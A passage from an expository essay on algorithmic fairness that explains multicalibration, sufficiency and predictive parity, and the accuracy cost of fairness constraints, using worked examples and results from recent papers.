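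Broward gave noisier results. The sufficiency gap for race fell with more training cases, while the separation gap for race settled at about 0.05. The sufficiency gap for gender stayed at about 0.03. Much of that gender gap could be chance rather than a violation that more data wouldn't remove, because the estimate averages absolute differences, which are positive even when the true rates are equal. Liu and colleagues used eight score intervals for this dataset, so each interval held about 180 test cases. If a fifth of these were women, chance alone would produce an estimated gap of roughly 0.02.

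### Many overlapping groups

A score can be calibrated for women, men, Black people and White people, and still be miscalibrated for Black women. Suppose there are 100 people in each combination of race and sex, all with a score of 0.5. If 40 of the Black women, 40 of the White men, 60 of the Black men and 60 of the White women repay, the repayment rate is 50% for each race and each sex. But the score is off by ten percentage points for every combination of the two.

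*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) introduced a stricter requirement called multicalibration. A multicalibrated score is approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection of possibly overlapping groups. The collection could contain every group that a short rule or small computer program can pick out from the features, so nobody has to list the groups in advance.

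Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, use a general form of the definition. An auditor is a function c that looks at a person's features and score and returns a number between −1 and 1. A score is multicalibrated with tolerance γ if every auditor in the collection satisfies

| E[ c(X,R) × (Y − R) ] | ≤ γ

An auditor that returns 1 for Black women with a score of 0.5 and 0 for everyone else tests one group at one score. In the example of 400 people, this group is a quarter of the population and has an error of 0.1, so the left side is 0.025. This definition multiplies the error by the group's share of the population, so it also gives small groups less protection. With a tolerance of 0.1, it places no limit on the error in a group smaller than 10% of the population.

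Hébert-Johnson and her colleagues showed that for any collection of large groups there is a multicalibrated score only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. Their algorithm starts from any score, searches for a group and a score value at which the score is wrong, corrects it there, and repeats. Each correction lowers the squared loss, which can't fall below zero, so the search must end. In the example, replacing 0.5 with 0.4 or 0.6 for each combination of race and sex lowers the squared loss by 0.01. Multicalibration therefore needn't raise the loss, as long as the model is allowed to become more complex.

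### Does minimising loss produce multicalibration?

If the class of models contains the true probabilities, the model with the lowest loss will be multicalibrated, for the same reason that it satisfies sufficiency. In practice, model classes rarely contain the true probabilities, and the model with the lowest loss in a simple class may not be calibrated even for the population as a whole.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, give an example with a single feature x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true probability of the outcome is 0.4 if x is below one half and 0.6 if it is above. The straight line with the lowest squared loss is 0.35 + 0.3x (the paper prints a steeper line, 0.2 + 0.6x, which fits worse). The average score equals the overall outcome rate, but people just below the midpoint get scores of nearly 0.5 although only 40%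 of them have the outcome. Across the whole population, the score differs from the true probability by about 0.04 on average. A straight line cannot lower the scores just below the midpoint without also changing the others.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that large neural networks mostly avoid this problem. Their auditors are all the functions that a network with k nodes can compute. For all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, every n-node network whose squared loss is within ε of the lowest possible for its size is multicalibrated with tolerance √(α + ε). α can be any positive number, and a smaller α gives a stricter tolerance but allows more exceptional values of n. Unlike Liu and colleagues' theorem, this one doesn't require the network's predictions to be close to the true probabilities.

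The proof uses the fact that one network can contain another. If a network of size n isn't multicalibrated, some small auditor network can identify people whose scores are wrong in a consistent direction. Attaching the auditor to the original network and shifting the score by a multiple of the auditor's output gives a network with about k more nodes and a loss lower by more than α + ε. If the original network was within ε of the best for its size, the lowest achievable loss must drop by more than α between size n and the larger size. The lowest achievable loss starts at 1 or less, never rises as networks grow and never goes below zero, so there can be at most 1/α such drops as we move up in steps of k + 2 nodes. There are k + 2 possible starting sizes, so at most (k + 2)/α sizes are exceptions.

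For auditors with 100 nodes and a tolerance of 0.1, up to 10,200 network sizes could be exceptions. A size chosen at random between 1 and about a million nodes would have at most a 1% chance of being one. A tolerance of 0.01 raises the possible number of exceptions to about a million. Błasiok and colleagues show that a small penalty on each node avoids the exceptional sizes altogether, because the training objective then favours a network that a few more nodes would not improve much.

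However, this result concerns which networks exist, not which ones training will find. It assumes a network whose loss over the whole population is nearly the lowest possible for its size. Engineers train on a finite sample with stochastic gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps and may stop far from the best network. The theorem doesn't cover this procedure or specify how many cases it would need. Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading their result as "fairness comes for free from optimizing neural networks". Globus-Harris and Livni Navon add that the result isn't constructive, because for a network of a given depth, it doesn't identify the smaller networks whose groups it protects.

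### What trained models achieve without correction

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) measured how well calibrated trained models were for different groups in nine datasets: five tables of data about people, two collections of text and two of images. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each dataset, such as Black women or married people over 60. They had to choose the groups by judgement because any imperfect model is miscalibrated for some group, such as the people it is wrong about.

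They compared uncorrected models with two multicalibration algorithms, the original and one from 2023, and with older methods that ignore groups. One of these older methods, isotonic regression, replaces each score with an estimated outcome rate while preserving the order of the scores. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. Their main measure is the worst group's smoothed calibration error, roughly the average distance between scores and outcome rates after smoothing over nearby scores.

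The results for MEPS, a medical dataset with about 10,000 cases, are typical of most of the tables:

| Model | No correction | Original multicalibration algorithm | Newer multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
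| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Neither multicalibration algorithm made a statistically significant improvement to the neural network, the random forest or logistic regression. These three models also had low calibration errors over the whole population, from 0.021 to 0.024. The other three had high errors, and correction helped them. The original algorithm gave the same results for all six models, probably because its best setting used all the training data for the correction and left none for training the model itself.

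On three of the other tables, Bank Marketing, ACS Income and Credit Default, the algorithms reduced the worst group's error by at most 0.01 for models that were already well calibrated. On HMDA, a set of mortgage applications, they reduced it by 0.03 to 0.07 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. Hansen and colleagues suspect that the uncorrected models were less calibrated on HMDA because it is a harder prediction problem. They repeated the experiments on tables with a second set of groups and reached largely the same conclusions.

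These figures support a weaker claim than "trained models are multicalibrated". An error of 0.086 means that the neural network's scores are off by nearly nine percentage points on average in the worst group, more than three times its error for the whole population. Hansen and colleagues found that the available algorithms could rarely do better, not that the error was small. Part of the error must be due to chance, since the worst of many small groups will look poorly calibrated even if the scores match the true probabilities.

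The measure also counts errors that all groups share, which don't violate sufficiency. Isotonic regression, which uses no group information, cut the worst-group error of naive Bayes from 0.287 to 0.122, so a large part of that model's error was shared. For support vector machines on the same data, isotonic regression slightly increased the worst-group error.

Images and text gave a different picture. The original multicalibration algorithm improved the worst group's error in five of six experiments:

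- from 0.07 to 0.02 for a vision transformer on Camelyon17, a set of medical images
- from 0.09 to 0.05 for a network classifying Amazon reviews
- from 0.06 to 0.043 for DistilBERT, a small language model, classifying toxic comments

DistilBERT improved the least of the five, and isotonic regression worked even better for it, reaching 0.032. The largest models in the study had about 90 million parameters, far fewer than the leading language models of 2026, so we can't infer from these results how well calibrated those are.

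Jin, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, came to a less favourable view of uncorrected models. They took a trained model's score and added many small decision trees, each of which could divide people by their score and by their membership of a group. They trained the trees simply to minimise squared loss. For comparison, they also tried a much simpler correction that only makes the average score in each group match the group's average outcome, a property called multiaccuracy. The worst-group errors, on the same smoothed measure, were as follows:

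| Task | No correction | Group averages corrected | Trees added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying skin lesions | 0.291 | 0.169 | 0.089 |
| Predicting whether income exceeds $50,000 | 0.282 | 0.094 | 0.087 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.025 |
| Estimating age from a photograph | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.021 |
| Predicting income | 0.155 | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| Predicting travel time to work | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.032 |

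The two studies differ most on tabular data, where Jin and colleagues used linear models as their uncorrected baselines. These models predicted poorly. Adding the trees cut the squared loss for predicting income above $50,000 from 0.183 to 0.143, so the baseline's excess risk was at least about 0.04. Under the shorter form of the excess-risk bound, that is enough to allow an average gap of 0.2. For travel time, the squared loss fell only from 0.0302 to 0.0298, and this was the only task where the uncorrected model already had a low multicalibration error when errors were weighted by group size. Both results are what we would expect from the theorem.

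Poor baselines may not explain everything, because logistic regression is also linear and did well in Hansen and colleagues' tests. Jin and colleagues used about 50 groups per table, and the worst of 50 groups tends to be worse than the worst of 20. Their trees could also use group membership directly. Correcting the group averages achieved most of the improvement on all three tables. The remaining errors within particular score ranges mattered more for images and text, where the trees did much better than correcting the averages.

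Globus-Harris and Livni Navon prove what guarantees follow from retraining a model in rounds, each time giving it its own previous score as an extra feature. Retraining stops when the squared loss no longer falls by a set amount. If the model can raise or lower the scores of a whole group, the result is multiaccurate. If it can also limit that change to people in a particular score range, the result is multicalibrated once the final scores are rounded to a limited number of values. The rounding matters because unrounded scores can follow the true probabilities closely and still be slightly wrong at almost every exact value. The paper reports no experiments.

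Correction also uses data that could have improved the model. A neural network usually fits its training cases so closely that they don't reveal the errors it makes on new people, so correction needs cases the network wasn't trained on. With neural networks on HMDA, Hansen and colleagues got the lowest worst-group error by reserving 40% of the training data for correction, but the highest accuracy by reserving 10%. Accuracy was about two percentage points lower with 40% reserved than with 10%. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon note that even the best methods need a number of cases proportional to 1/ε³ to reach a multicalibration error of ε, so halving the error takes about eight times as many cases.

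## When do a well-trained model's predictions still mean different things for different groups?

More data and better training reduce violations of sufficiency but can't remove all of them. Some remain when group membership helps predict the outcome but isn't among the model's inputs and can't be inferred from them. Turning scores into yes-or-no decisions can create others, even if every score equals the true probability.

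### Models that cannot see the group

In the simplest case, everyone has the same features. Half of the population belongs to group a, where the outcome has a true probability of 0.6, and half belongs to group b, where the probability is 0.4. A model without access to the group has to give everyone the same score, and 0.5 gives the lowest loss. At this score, the outcome occurs for 60% of people in group a and 40% in group b, compared with 50% overall, so the sufficiency gap is 0.1.

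The excess squared loss is 0.1² = 0.01, so the theorem of Liu and colleagues limits the gap to at most 4 × √0.01 = 0.4. The shorter argument has a constant of 1 instead of 4, so its bound is 0.1, which equals the actual gap.

If the outcome is loan repayment, the lender underestimates group a's chance of repaying and overestimates group b's. Letting the model use group membership corrects both errors. The scores become 0.6 for group a and 0.4 for group b, which satisfies sufficiency, and the squared loss falls from 0.25 to 0.24. At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. But the lender now accepts everyone in group a and rejects everyone in group b, which sufficiency allows because it doesn't limit differences in selection rates.

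### When no score can satisfy sufficiency

Most models that lack the group attribute have other features that partly reveal it. Benger and Ligett prove that no score computed from these features can satisfy sufficiency if the features carry less information about the group than the outcome does, that is, if I(A;X) < I(A;Y).

The proof applies the chain rule to the information that the score and the outcome together carry about the group. We can count the score first or the outcome first:

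I(A;R,Y) = I(A;R) + I(A;Y|R)

I(A;R,Y) = I(A;Y) + I(A;R|Y)

Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

I(A;Y|R) = I(A;R|Y) + I(A;Y) − I(A;R)

The left side is the violation of sufficiency. The first term on the right is the violation of separation, which is never negative. The score is computed from the features, so I(A;R) can't exceed I(A;X). Hence

I(A;Y|R) ≥ I(A;Y) − I(A;X)

In the example where everyone has the same features, I(A;X) is zero and I(A;Y) is 0.029 bits. The violation is therefore at least 0.029 bits, and the score of 0.5 violates sufficiency by exactly that much.

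Benger and Ligett illustrate the result with three simulated populations. In each, the features take four values, with outcome probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The populations differ only in how group membership relates to the features and the outcome. For each population, they draw 10,000 predictors at random and compute how far each departs from sufficiency and separation.

| Population | I(A;X), bits | I(A;Y), bits | I(A;Y\|X), bits | Can a score satisfy sufficiency? |
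|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.393 | 0.055 | 0 | Yes, including the best score |
| 2 | 0.152 | 0.011 | 0.036 | Yes, but not the best score |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.074 | No |

Values calculated from the group probabilities printed in the paper differ somewhat from those in its table, but the same populations satisfy the theorem's condition either way.

The second population is the most relevant to whether fairness reduces accuracy, because it shows that even sufficiency can make predictions worse when the model has no access to the group. The four feature values have different outcome probabilities, so a score that keeps all the information about the outcome must distinguish all four. Such a score violates sufficiency by I(A;Y|X), or 0.036 bits, while giving everyone the same score would violate it by only 0.011 bits. Some scores satisfy sufficiency exactly, but all of them lose information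 about the outcome.

### Removing race or sex from the data

Developers often delete race or sex from the data to try to make a model fair, a practice known as "fairness through unawareness". Benger and Ligett regard their theorem as further evidence against this practice, because deleting the attribute can make sufficiency impossible to achieve.

The theorem's condition is probably rare in detailed data, though. If the two groups were the same size and had the base rates from the recomputed COMPAS figures, the outcome would carry about 0.013 bits of information about race. That is as much as a single feature that let us guess a person's race correctly 57% of the time. Criminal history, age and neighbourhood together could easily reveal more.

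Sufficiency can fail even where the theorem doesn't apply, as the second population shows. For a well-trained model, sufficiency depends on I(A;Y|X), which may be small in practice, as Liu and colleagues' results for the Adult data without gender and race suggest. But a developer who never collects the group attribute can't check whether it is small for their own model.

Multicalibration covers only groups that an auditor can identify from the features, so a multicalibrated model's predictions can still mean different things for other groups. Someone who uses the scores later can't always correct this. Benger and Ligett show that if a score or other summary of the data carries less information about the group than the outcome does, nothing computed from that summary alone can satisfy sufficiency. In the extreme case, a summary designed to reveal nothing about the group rules out sufficiency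 whenever base rates differ.

### Why calibrated scores give unequal decisions

Suppose the scores are perfect, like the true-probability score in the invented population of 200 people. At a threshold of 0.5, a yes prediction combines people at 0.6 and 0.9, just as the merged score did. Precision is therefore 75% in group a (60 of 80 people) and 67.5% in group b (27 of 40).

Precision differs between the groups because their scores are distributed differently above the threshold. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) proves that when a score is calibrated within groups, each group's precision equals the average score of its accepted members. Half of the people accepted from group a score 0.9, but only a quarter of those accepted from group b do.

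A common threshold applies the same standard to people at the margin in every group. Precision averages over everyone above the threshold, including people far from the margin, so it can differ between groups even when the threshold is the same. Comparing precision across groups is therefore a poor way to tell whether a decision-maker held them to the same standard. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality.

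A single threshold can sometimes equalize precision between groups. If the bank accepts only people who score 0.9, precision is 90% in both groups, but accuracy falls from 75.5% to 68.5%. Canetti and colleagues construct a calibrated score for which a single threshold equalizes precision only if it accepts nobody below the highest score.

### What equal precision costs

The bank does better by treating the groups differently. Suppose it rejects 20 of the 30 people in group b who score 0.6. It then accepts 20 people from that group, 10 at 0.6 and 10 at 0.9. Of these, 15 have the outcome, so precision is 75% in both groups. But 12 of the 20 newly rejected people would have had the outcome, so the bank now makes 8 correct decisions about them instead of 12. Accuracy falls from 75.5% to 73.5%, which is the highest any rule with equal precision can reach.

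So requiring predictive parity can reduce accuracy, even though the score satisfies sufficiency without losing any. The claim that good prediction already provides one kind of fairness applies to scores, but not to the decisions people make with them.

The loss of accuracy depends on how close people's probabilities are to the threshold. Reversing the decision about someone with probability p loses |2p − 1| correct decisions on average, which is 0.2 for a person at 0.6 but only 0.02 for a person at 0.51. If many people have probabilities close to 0.5, a decision-maker can shift the thresholds slightly and lose almost no accuracy. In that case, doubling the shift roughly quadruples the loss. The invented population has nobody between 0.2 and 0.6, so its loss is unusually large for a gap of 7.5 points.

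### When the best-qualified people are rejected

Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, work out the best decision rule subject to equal precision. They minimise a cost-sensitive risk:

c × P(yes, Y = 0) + (1 − c) × P(no, Y = 1)

Here c sets how bad a mistaken yes is compared with a mistaken no. At c = 0.5, minimising the risk is the same as maximising accuracy. Without a fairness requirement, the best rule is to predict yes whenever the probability exceeds c.

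They then give a condition under which the best rule with equal precision consists of one threshold for each group, with a lottery for people exactly at the threshold if necessary. When the common threshold c is applied to every group, the lowest precision in any group must be at least as high as the highest base rate. In the invented population, the lowest precision is 67.5% and the highest base rate is 64%, so the condition narrowly holds. It always holds if no group's base rate exceeds c, as when a bank lends only above an 86% probability of repayment and no group's repayment rate is higher than 86%.

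If every group must have the same fixed precision, accepted people bring the same benefit on average, however many are accepted. So if accepting people is worthwhile at that precision, the decision-maker wants to accept as many as possible. When the required precision is above a group's base rate, the decision-maker does this by accepting people from the highest probability down until the average probability among those accepted falls to the required precision, which amounts to using an ordinary threshold.

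When the precision required for a group is below its base rate, no ordinary threshold works. Accepting the whole group gives a precision equal to the base rate, and raising the threshold only increases it. To lower the precision, the decision-maker has to reject the group's best-qualified members while accepting its least qualified. Zeng and colleagues prove that when their condition fails in a particular way and the group with the lower precision is a large enough majority, no optimal rule simply applies a threshold to each group.

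*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) reaches the same conclusion for a general utility function. In its numerical example, a bank gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 from a default, so without a fairness requirement it lends to everyone whose probability of repayment exceeds 0.3. The base rate of repayment is about 40% in the disadvantaged group and 60% in the advantaged group. At the common threshold, precision (the share of approved applicants who repay) is 51% in the disadvantaged group and 63% in the advantaged group.

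| Relative size of the groups | Disadvantaged group: who gets a loan | Advantaged group: who gets a loan | Precision in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Above 0.44 | Above 0.08 | 60% |
| Advantaged group one-tenth as large | Above 0.37 | Below 0.84 | 56% |

When the groups are equal in size, the requirement makes loans harder to get for the disadvantaged group and easier for the advantaged one. When the advantaged group is small, the bank prefers to accept lower precision for that group so it can keep more customers from the larger one. It refuses loans to about one in eight members of the advantaged group, the ones most likely to repay.

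We can calculate from the published thresholds and distributions that equal precision costs the bank about 5% of its profit in the first case and 7% in the second. If the bank had to accept the best-qualified people first in each group, the loss in the second case would rise to about 10%. Zeng and colleagues recommend choosing a different fairness criterion when their condition fails, and their algorithm checks the condition before adjusting any thresholds.

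### How much accuracy do these adjustments cost?

When the condition holds, the loss of accuracy in Zeng and colleagues' experiments is usually small. They first simulated two groups for which they could calculate the best possible rules. They set the majority group's base rate at 20% and varied the base rate of the minority group, which made up 30% of the population.

| Minority base rate | Gap in precision without a fairness requirement | Highest accuracy without the requirement | Highest accuracy with equal precision |
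|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| 30% | 2.4 points | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| 40% | 5.0 points | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| 50% | 7.8 points | 77.7% | 77.5% |
| 60% | 11.3 points | 78.1% | 77.8% |

Closing a gap of more than 11 points reduced accuracy by only 0.3 points, because the features in this simulation vary continuously and there are always people close to the threshold.

The algorithm first trains a model normally, then searches for thresholds that equalise precision between groups. On simulated data with a minority base rate of 60%, it reduced the average gap from 11.3 to 3.8 points. When the base rates were equal, it left a gap of 4.9 points, although the true gap in that case is zero. Much of the remaining gap must therefore be sampling noise in the 5,000 test cases.

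They repeated the comparison 100 times on each of the Adult and COMPAS datasets with a small neural network. Accuracy hardly changed, and the reduction in the precision gap was statistically significant on both. They also tested a larger network on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of faces. The task was to recognise attributes such as glasses or a smile, and the groups were men and women. One of the 27 attributes, "young", did not meet their condition. The algorithm narrowed the gap for 21 of the other 26 and widened it for five. For "wearing earrings", the gap fell from 20.7 to 7.5 points and accuracy fell from 90.8% to 88.9%. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points for "big lips" and by no more than 0.4 points for any other attribute.

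These experiments measure accuracy but show little about who gains or loses. Baumann and colleagues examined the decision thresholds, using a logistic regression trained on ProPublica's recidivism data. They compared White defendants, whose base rate was 40%, with all other defendants, whose base rate was 49%. A positive decision meant detention, and they varied how heavily the decision-maker weighed each kind of mistake.

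| Weighing of mistakes | Common threshold | Precision for White and non-White defendants | Thresholds for equal precision, White and non-White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally bad | 0.50 | 65% and 68% | 0.52 and 0.49 |
| Tenfold penalty for detaining someone who would not reoffend | 0.85 | 92% and 92% | 0.84 and 0.85 |
| Tenfold penalty for releasing someone who reoffends | 0.15 | 42% and 50% | 0.27 and 0.05 |

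The same model satisfies predictive parity at one threshold and misses it by eight points at another. This weakens Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, since precision that matches at one threshold may not match at the one a judge uses. In the last row, equal precision would mean detaining non-White defendants with a 5% risk of reoffending while releasing White defendants with a 25% risk, which few people who ask for a fairness constraint would want.

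Canetti and colleagues found an effect in the same direction when they analysed COMPAS scores. Equalising precision led to a more lenient rule for White defendants. They expect this whenever one group's scores tend to be higher than another's throughout the range above the threshold. The group with lower scores will have lower precision, and the only way to raise it is to set a higher threshold for that group.

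### Requiring a "no" to mean the same as well

Sufficiency of decisions requires predictive parity and also requires that rejected people have the outcome equally often in every group. In the invented population, the common threshold of 0.5 meets this second requirement because everyone it rejects has a 0.2 probability of having the outcome. Equalising precision violates the requirement, because 30% of the people rejected from group b then have the outcome, compared with 20% in group a.

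| Rule in the invented population | Accepted people with the outcome, a and b | Rejected people with the outcome, a and b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold of 0.5 | 75% and 67.5% | 20% and 20% | 75.5% |
| Reject 20 of group b's people at 0.6 | 75% and 75% | 20% and 30% | 73.5% |
| Accept only people at 0.9 | 90% and 90% | 47% and 33% | 68.5% |
| Most accurate rule that equalises both | 76.5% and 76.5% | 31% and 31% | 72.6% |

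The last rule makes yes and no mean the same in both groups, but it treats people with the same score differently depending on their group. It accepts everyone with a score of 0.9 and uses a lottery for people with a score of 0.6. In that lottery, members of group a have an 82% chance of a yes and members of group b have a 27% chance, although they are equally likely to have the outcome.

Even with a separate threshold for each group, positive and negative predictions often can't both be made equally reliable across groups. Canetti and colleagues give an example in which both groups have a base rate of 50%, but one group's scores are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 while the other's are concentrated around 0.5. The first group is easier to classify, so both its positive and its negative predictions can be more reliable. Raising the second group's threshold makes its positive predictions more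 reliable but its negative predictions less reliable, and no pair of thresholds equalises both.

Baumann and colleagues show that, to satisfy both requirements in such cases, a decision maker must accept fewer people from one group than the required precision allows, while keeping the average probability of the outcome among those accepted the same. This means rejecting some people in that group while accepting others who are less likely to have the outcome. They state that the best rule does this in all but one of the groups, unless separate thresholds already satisfy both requirements at the chosen precision, as they do for the best rule in the invented population.

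Canetti and colleagues also consider leaving some decisions to another process, such as a human reviewer. In the invented population, the bank could accept people with a score of 0.9, reject those with a score of 0.2 and refer the 70 people with a score of 0.6. Its acceptances would then be correct 90% of the time and its rejections 80% of the time in both groups.

The bank could go further and refer 40 people from each group, chosen so that the remaining 60 have the same mix of scores. Any common threshold would then give equal precision and equal error rates among those remaining. But the bank would have to refer 30 people from group a who score 0.9 and 40 from group b who score 0.2, the people about whom its predictions are most certain. The incompatibility theorems still apply to the whole process, so some of the inequality will return in the decisions about the 80 people referred, unless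 the reviewer makes no mistakes.

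## Must other fairness criteria cost accuracy?

Tang and colleagues also conclude from the idea that unconstrained learning can produce sufficiency that criteria incompatible with sufficiency "will necessarily involve trade-offs between fairness and accuracy" compared with unconstrained optimisation. They give no proof. It is easy to build one from the identities above, but it applies only to log loss and to comparisons between a fair score and the best possible one, so "necessarily" is too strong outside those limits.

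### A proof for log loss

Suppose no score can satisfy both a given criterion and sufficiency in some population. Any score R that satisfies the criterion then violates sufficiency, so I(A;Y|R) is above zero. By the ceiling derived earlier, R carries less information about Y than the features and the group together, by at least I(A;Y|R). Its log loss therefore exceeds the Bayes-optimal score's by at least the same amount. The same reasoning works for squared loss.

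When the outcome is yes or no and base rates differ between groups, the incompatibility theorems show that independence conflicts with sufficiency, and so does separation unless perfect prediction is possible. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives a short proof for independence. Under sufficiency, people with the same score have the same outcome rate in both groups, and averaging these rates over a group gives its base rate. Under independence, both groups have the same mix of scores, so their base rates must be equal, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

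### How much information is lost?

The chain-rule identity that Benger and Ligett use to show when sufficiency is out of reach also gives the size of the loss:

I(A;Y|R) = I(A;R|Y) + I(A;Y) − I(A;R)

Under independence the last term is zero, so the violation of sufficiency is at least I(A;Y), the information that the outcome gives about the group. In the invented population of 200 people, I(A;Y) is 0.046 bits. Under separation the first term on the right is zero, so the violation is I(A;Y) − I(A;R). With two outcomes and unequal base rates, this difference is zero only if the score predicts perfectly.

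These are lower limits. We can work out the best scores exactly for the invented population. Group a has 20 people with a true probability of 0.2, 40 with 0.6 and 40 with 0.9. Group b has 60, 30 and 10 people with those same probabilities.

| Requirement | Values of the best score | Information lost (bits) | Violation of sufficiency (bits) | Excess squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
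| Independence | 0.2, 0.4, 0.75, 0.9 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Separation | 0.29, 0.47, 0.71, 0.84 | 0.086 | 0.036 | 0.025 |

The best score that satisfies independence ranks people within their group and gives equal ranks equal scores. The top tenth of each group gets 0.9. The next 30% gets 0.75, although their true probability is 0.9 in group a and 0.6 in group b. Someone who knew each person's group could recover each person's true probability from this score, so the whole loss in accuracy comes from violating sufficiency.

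Under separation, by contrast, the score at any given false positive rate can identify no larger a share of the people with the outcome than is possible in the group where they are harder to identify. It therefore loses information about differences within groups as well as between them, and knowing the group would recover less than half of that information. Both requirements lose about a third of the 0.253 bits available.

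### Bounds that need fewer details

The best fair score is hard to find when nobody knows the true probabilities. Liu and colleagues give a bound that depends on only a few summary quantities. They prove that the Bayes-optimal score's separation gap, their measure of departures from separation, satisfies

separation gap ≥ noise × variation in base rates

The noise is the average of p(1 − p) over everyone's true probability p, divided by the same expression for the overall base rate. It is 0 if the outcome is perfectly predictable and 1 if the features and group don't help predict it. The variation is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall one. In the invented population, the noise is 0.1705/0.2498 = 0.683 and the variation is 0.125, so the gap must be at least 0.085, which is also its actual size.

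For any other score, the bound falls by 2√(excess risk / κ), where κ is 1 for squared loss. A score with no separation gap must therefore have an excess squared loss of at least (0.085/2)², or 0.0018. The true minimum in the table is more than ten times that, so the bound proves that separation reduces accuracy but is a poor estimate of how much. Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound for independence without the noise factor, so better features can make the accuracy lost to separation small, but not the accuracy lost to independence.

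Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replace such inequalities with an equation. It applies to any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

imbalance + miscalibration = squared loss × [P(group a | Y = 1) − P(group a | Y = 0)]

Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcome rates at the same score. Both are weighted averages that give more weight to scores or outcomes that are common and include many people from each group. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the "total unfairness budget".

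| Score in the invented population | Squared loss | Imbalance | Miscalibration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.171 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.043 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 merged into 0.725 | 0.184 | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.046 |

Merging two scores lowers the imbalance, but it raises miscalibration by more, and the total grows with the loss. A score that satisfied separation would have no imbalance and would carry the entire total as miscalibration. (With two groups, the separation gap is twice the imbalance if the same group has the higher average score for both outcomes, which is why Liu and colleagues' bound is exact here.)

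Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are better seen as complements than as rivals, since a lower squared loss always shrinks the total. This is compatible with the proof above, because requiring one particular term to be zero still raises squared loss. The total is also a doubtful measure of fairness, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, as Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge.

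### The cost in correct decisions

None of this yet gives the number of correct decisions lost. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, set out the most accurate rules under two requirements. One is equal selection rates. The other is equal true positive rates, often called equal opportunity, where the true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome who get a yes. In both cases the best rule gives each group its own threshold. For equal selection rates it is

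threshold = 1/2 ± λ / (2 × the group's share of the population)

with a plus for the group that would otherwise get more positive decisions and a minus for the other. The number λ starts at zero and rises until the gap closes. For equal true positive rates the formula is

threshold = 1 / (2 ∓ λ / s)

where s is the share of the whole population who belong to the group and have the outcome, and the minus applies to the group with the higher rate. The formulas use only people's true probabilities and groups, so we can apply them to the invented population directly.

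Without a fairness requirement, the bank accepts everyone at 0.6 or 0.9, which is 80 people from group a and 40 from group b. Any λ between 0.1 and 0.3 equalises selection rates. With λ = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.7 for group a and 0.3 for group b, and the bank accepts 40 people from each. It now rejects the 40 members of group a at 0.6. Each rejection lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.2, so the total falls from 151 to 143 and accuracy from 75.5% to 71.5%.

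Equalising true positive rates requires a λ of about 0.107, which gives thresholds of 0.6 and 0.39. The 40 members of group a at 0.6 are then exactly on their threshold, and a lottery accepts about 14 of them. Separation, which also requires equal false positive rates, needs lotteries in both groups.

| Requirement | Group a, accepted at 0.6 | Group b, accepted at 0.6 | Accuracy | Accuracy if the rule can't use the group |
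|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 40 | 30 of 30 | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Equal true positive rates | 14 of 40 | 30 of 30 | 72.9% | 60.7% |
| Equal true and false positive rates | 7 of 40 | 26 of 30 | 71.7% | 51.5% |
| Equal selection rates | 0 of 40 | 30 of 30 | 71.5% | 51.5% |

A blind rule, which can't use the group (last column), must treat everyone with the same features alike. Group a has more people at 0.6 and 0.9, and group b has more at 0.2, so any blind rule that favours people with better prospects selects more of group a. The most accurate blind rule with equal selection rates accepts everybody, so its accuracy is the overall base rate. With equal true positive rates, the most accurate blind rule accepts everyone at 0.6 but only 26% of people at 0.9.

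For selection rates, the fairness requirement alone lowers accuracy by 4 points. Also banning the use of the group raises the loss to 24 points, even though knowing the group doesn't improve predictions of the outcome in this population. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, prove a similar result for designers who care about the groups' error rates and the gap between them. Under a condition on the inputs called group-balance, excluding group identity is worse for every such designer, however much weight they put on fairness.

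### Equal selection rates and good predictors

Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that for any predictor that satisfies independence, meaning it selects both groups at the same rate, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

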